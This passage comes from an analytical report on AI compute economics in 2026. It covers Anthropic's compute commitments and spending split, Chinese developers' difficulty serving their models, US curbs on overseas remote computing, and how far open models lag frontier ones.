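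If growth slows, these contracts could reverse the loop. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Anthropic's margins shrank that quarter as it spent more on computing.

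Anthropic also depends on its competitors. SpaceXAI accounts for more than a third of the $103 billion, and either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice after the initial periods. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of the rest, directly or through Broadcom's TPUs, and all three develop rival models.

### Customers, training and AI researchers

Anthropic treats its chips as a single pool for all its work. In the first half of 2026, it spent at most 27% of its computing budget on paying customers, at most 7% on free access to Claude, and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of Claude. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between customers and research in 2025. Its accounts show $19.2 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue, according to TechSpot, but only about $8 billion of the research figure paid for computing.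 The rest covered staff and other costs.

A developer should move a chip from serving customers to research if the research is worth more than the lost revenue. At the average of $6.84 in revenue per dollar spent on serving, the $5.9 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use could have brought in another $40 billion in six months. Customers probably wouldn't have bought that much more at the same prices, but Anthropic clearly expects its research to be worth much more than it costs.

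According to The AI Corner, the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects the leading developers to shift further towards training from a historical split of about 60% training and 40% inference. He argues that even if a megawatt of inference capacity brought in $60 million to $70 million, their boards would choose to build more advanced AI rather than pay out the profits. He acknowledges that most people in the industry expect the opposite.

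A developer with a stronger model than any on the market can sell access to it, but customers will pay at most for its advantage over the next best model. If the developer instead runs copies of the model on its own research, it keeps everything they produce. Keeping the model private also prevents competitors from training on its outputs, a practice called distillation that appears to be common. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other developers who trained on Claude's answers. That is about $2 billion of the $33 billion it earned in nine months.

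The developer may not need many chips to get this benefit. If research depends mainly on experiments, the copies should get only a few percent of the research chips, as in the earlier example with σ = 0.5. The developer could then also sell access to the model with little loss to its research. A model kept in-house earns nothing while the developer has to pay for chips, and access to it will sell for less once competitors have caught up. Keeping the model in-house therefore makes most sense if research depends more on labour than on experiments, and if older models bring in enough revenue in the meantime.

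### Training a strong model and serving it

Training a model takes many chips for a few months. Serving it takes chips for as long as people use it, and more as the number of users grows. Because a developer soon needs the training chips for its next model, it may be able to train a strong model but not serve everyone who wants it.

Chinese developers ran into this problem in 2025. In July, Beijing-based Moonshot released Kimi K2, which beat some leading American models on coding and science tests. Within days, Moonshot acknowledged that the service was extremely slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* also cites a report that DeepSeek delayed a model to avoid similar trouble.

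Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three developers shows how different the two abilities can be. The table scales the Chinese companies' 2025 figures up to a full year.

| Developer | Computing for research and development | Computing for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Z.ai | about $370 million | about $18 million |
| MiniMax | about $190 million | about $50 million |

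Anthropic spent 11 times as much as Z.ai on computing for research and 150 times as much on computing for customers, so Z.ai competed much more closely in training than in serving. Z.ai may have had few customers for reasons other than a shortage of chips.

A developer that is short of chips can publish its model's weights so that companies with chips can host the model for users. This also gets around export controls, since an American hosting company can buy chips that DeepSeek can't. But the host keeps most or all of the revenue, so gaining users does little to help the developer buy more chips. Publishing the weights also doesn't increase the number of copies the developer can run for its own research.

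A chip too slow for large training runs can still serve customers well if it has enough memory bandwidth. In *Ban the H20* (March 2025), Somala argued that US export controls aimed mainly at training and left China free to buy chips such as Nvidia's H20 for inference. The US government later restricted the H20 too, then allowed its sale again in July.

### US controls on chips and remote computing

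American companies have needed a licence to ship H100s to China since 2022. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) has also issued guidance that exporters should seek licences for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China. Chinese developers could still rent computing power from foreign companies that owned such chips outside China.

A new rule restricts this from 19 November 2026. It covers computing arrangements outside the US above a threshold of roughly 750 H100s, according to a Reuters report carried in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. BIS will decide case by case.

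The threshold is low for training but fairly high for inference. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, 750 H100s would need just over seven months to repeat the training of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Newer models probably need more. If the threshold is based on arithmetic performance, about 300 Blackwell chips would fall below it. They could run about 17,000 coding agents at once at the rate AgentPerf measured for GB300s.

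Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all access to foreign computing power, and that capacity in China could not make up for the loss. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around mid-2027.

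Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would less than double its average lag behind the frontier. Suppose each new Kimi model matches what the best closed models could do four months earlier. With a release every six months, Moonshot's latest model is between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. With a release every 12 months, it is between four and 16 months behind, or ten on average. Assuming the same four-month lag in both cases is optimistic, since a company with fewer chips may also be further behind on the day of each release.

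The expectation comes from one unnamed person and describes the worst case. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Other Chinese developers depend less on foreign data centres. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. However, the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training.

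Chip constraints are one cause of delay, and better safeguards against distillation appear to be another. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November, and a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on these safeguards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to slow updates to existing models first, and limits on remote computing to mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagships.

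### Why the advantage may fade

A competitor without access to the newest model or the most chips can wait for the same abilities to become cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

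Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, attribute such declines to better algorithms, better hardware and market forces. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the algorithms. They looked only at open models, which any company can host, and took the lowest price any provider charged for each, since competition should keep that price close to the cost. They also used current prices for old and new models alike, so that all of them ran on current hardware. They estimated that efficiency improves three- to tenfold a year, but the results depended heavily on the method. Output token prices fell only about half as fast as input token prices.

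At a five- to tenfold decline per year, a competitor with a tenth of the leader's chips could do the same amount of a given kind of work 12 to 17 months later. At a threefold decline, it would take about 25 months. These figures may be too optimistic because they come from benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that small models that learned from larger ones do particularly well on benchmarks but seem more brittle in general.

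Open-weight models let competitors skip much of the cost of training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight months apart, so a competitor could need more than four months to close the gap.

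Other tests also give longer lags:

| Comparison | Lag of open or Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Cyber tasks, UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 months |
| Cyber tasks, Epoch AI (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| Chinese models against American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months |

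The figures for the lag on public and private questions come from *How far behind are open models*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. Developers can tune their models to public questions, so the lag on private ones is probably closer to the difference users would notice. The cyber figures come from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The comparison of countries also comes from Epoch AI.

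An open model can also make up for a shortage of chips. In Li and Bye's projection, the same chips could run 11 to 58 times as many copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro as of a frontier model. A competitor with a tenth of the leader's chips could therefore run at least as many agents, though each would be less capable. The extra copies would not help with tasks that only the frontier model can do.

Competitors can also rent chips, which can quickly narrow a gap in computing power. Anthropic, for example, had about 54% as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and 68% a year later. Its suppliers now include Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest large backer.

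Developers have also become less dependent on Nvidia. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño. These alternatives mostly help companies that are already large, because a small developer can't commission its own chip and few can adapt their software to four kinds of hardware.

### What a few months are worth

Cheaper inference does not by itself reduce the leader's advantage, because the leader benefits from it too. If efficiency improves fivefold for two developers, the one with ten times the chips can still run ten times as many copies. The leader can also run an open model for easy tasks and save its best model for hard ones. Falling costs help a competitor catch up with what the leader could do last year, which may be enough to win customers but not to overtake the leader in research.

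A lead of a few months matters more if progress speeds up. Suppose a competitor makes the same progress as the leader, but four months later. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is always about 1.9 times as good as the competitor's. In the example of accelerating progress by Chan and colleagues, the leader would have completed nine doublings after 17 months and the competitor about 4.4, so the leader's software would be 24 times as good.

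This result holds only if research speeds itself up and the competitor stays four months behind. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. The lag would shrink if the competitor could copy the leader's methods sooner, and grow if it could not get enough chips.

So far, the feedback loop has not given any developer a secure lead. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. By late October, thezvi thought Anthropic again had the best model, Opus 5.5. Open models fell slightly further behind between October 2025 and May 2026, which is consistent with the leaders beginning to pull away, but by August the UK institute found that open models were catching up on cyber tasks.
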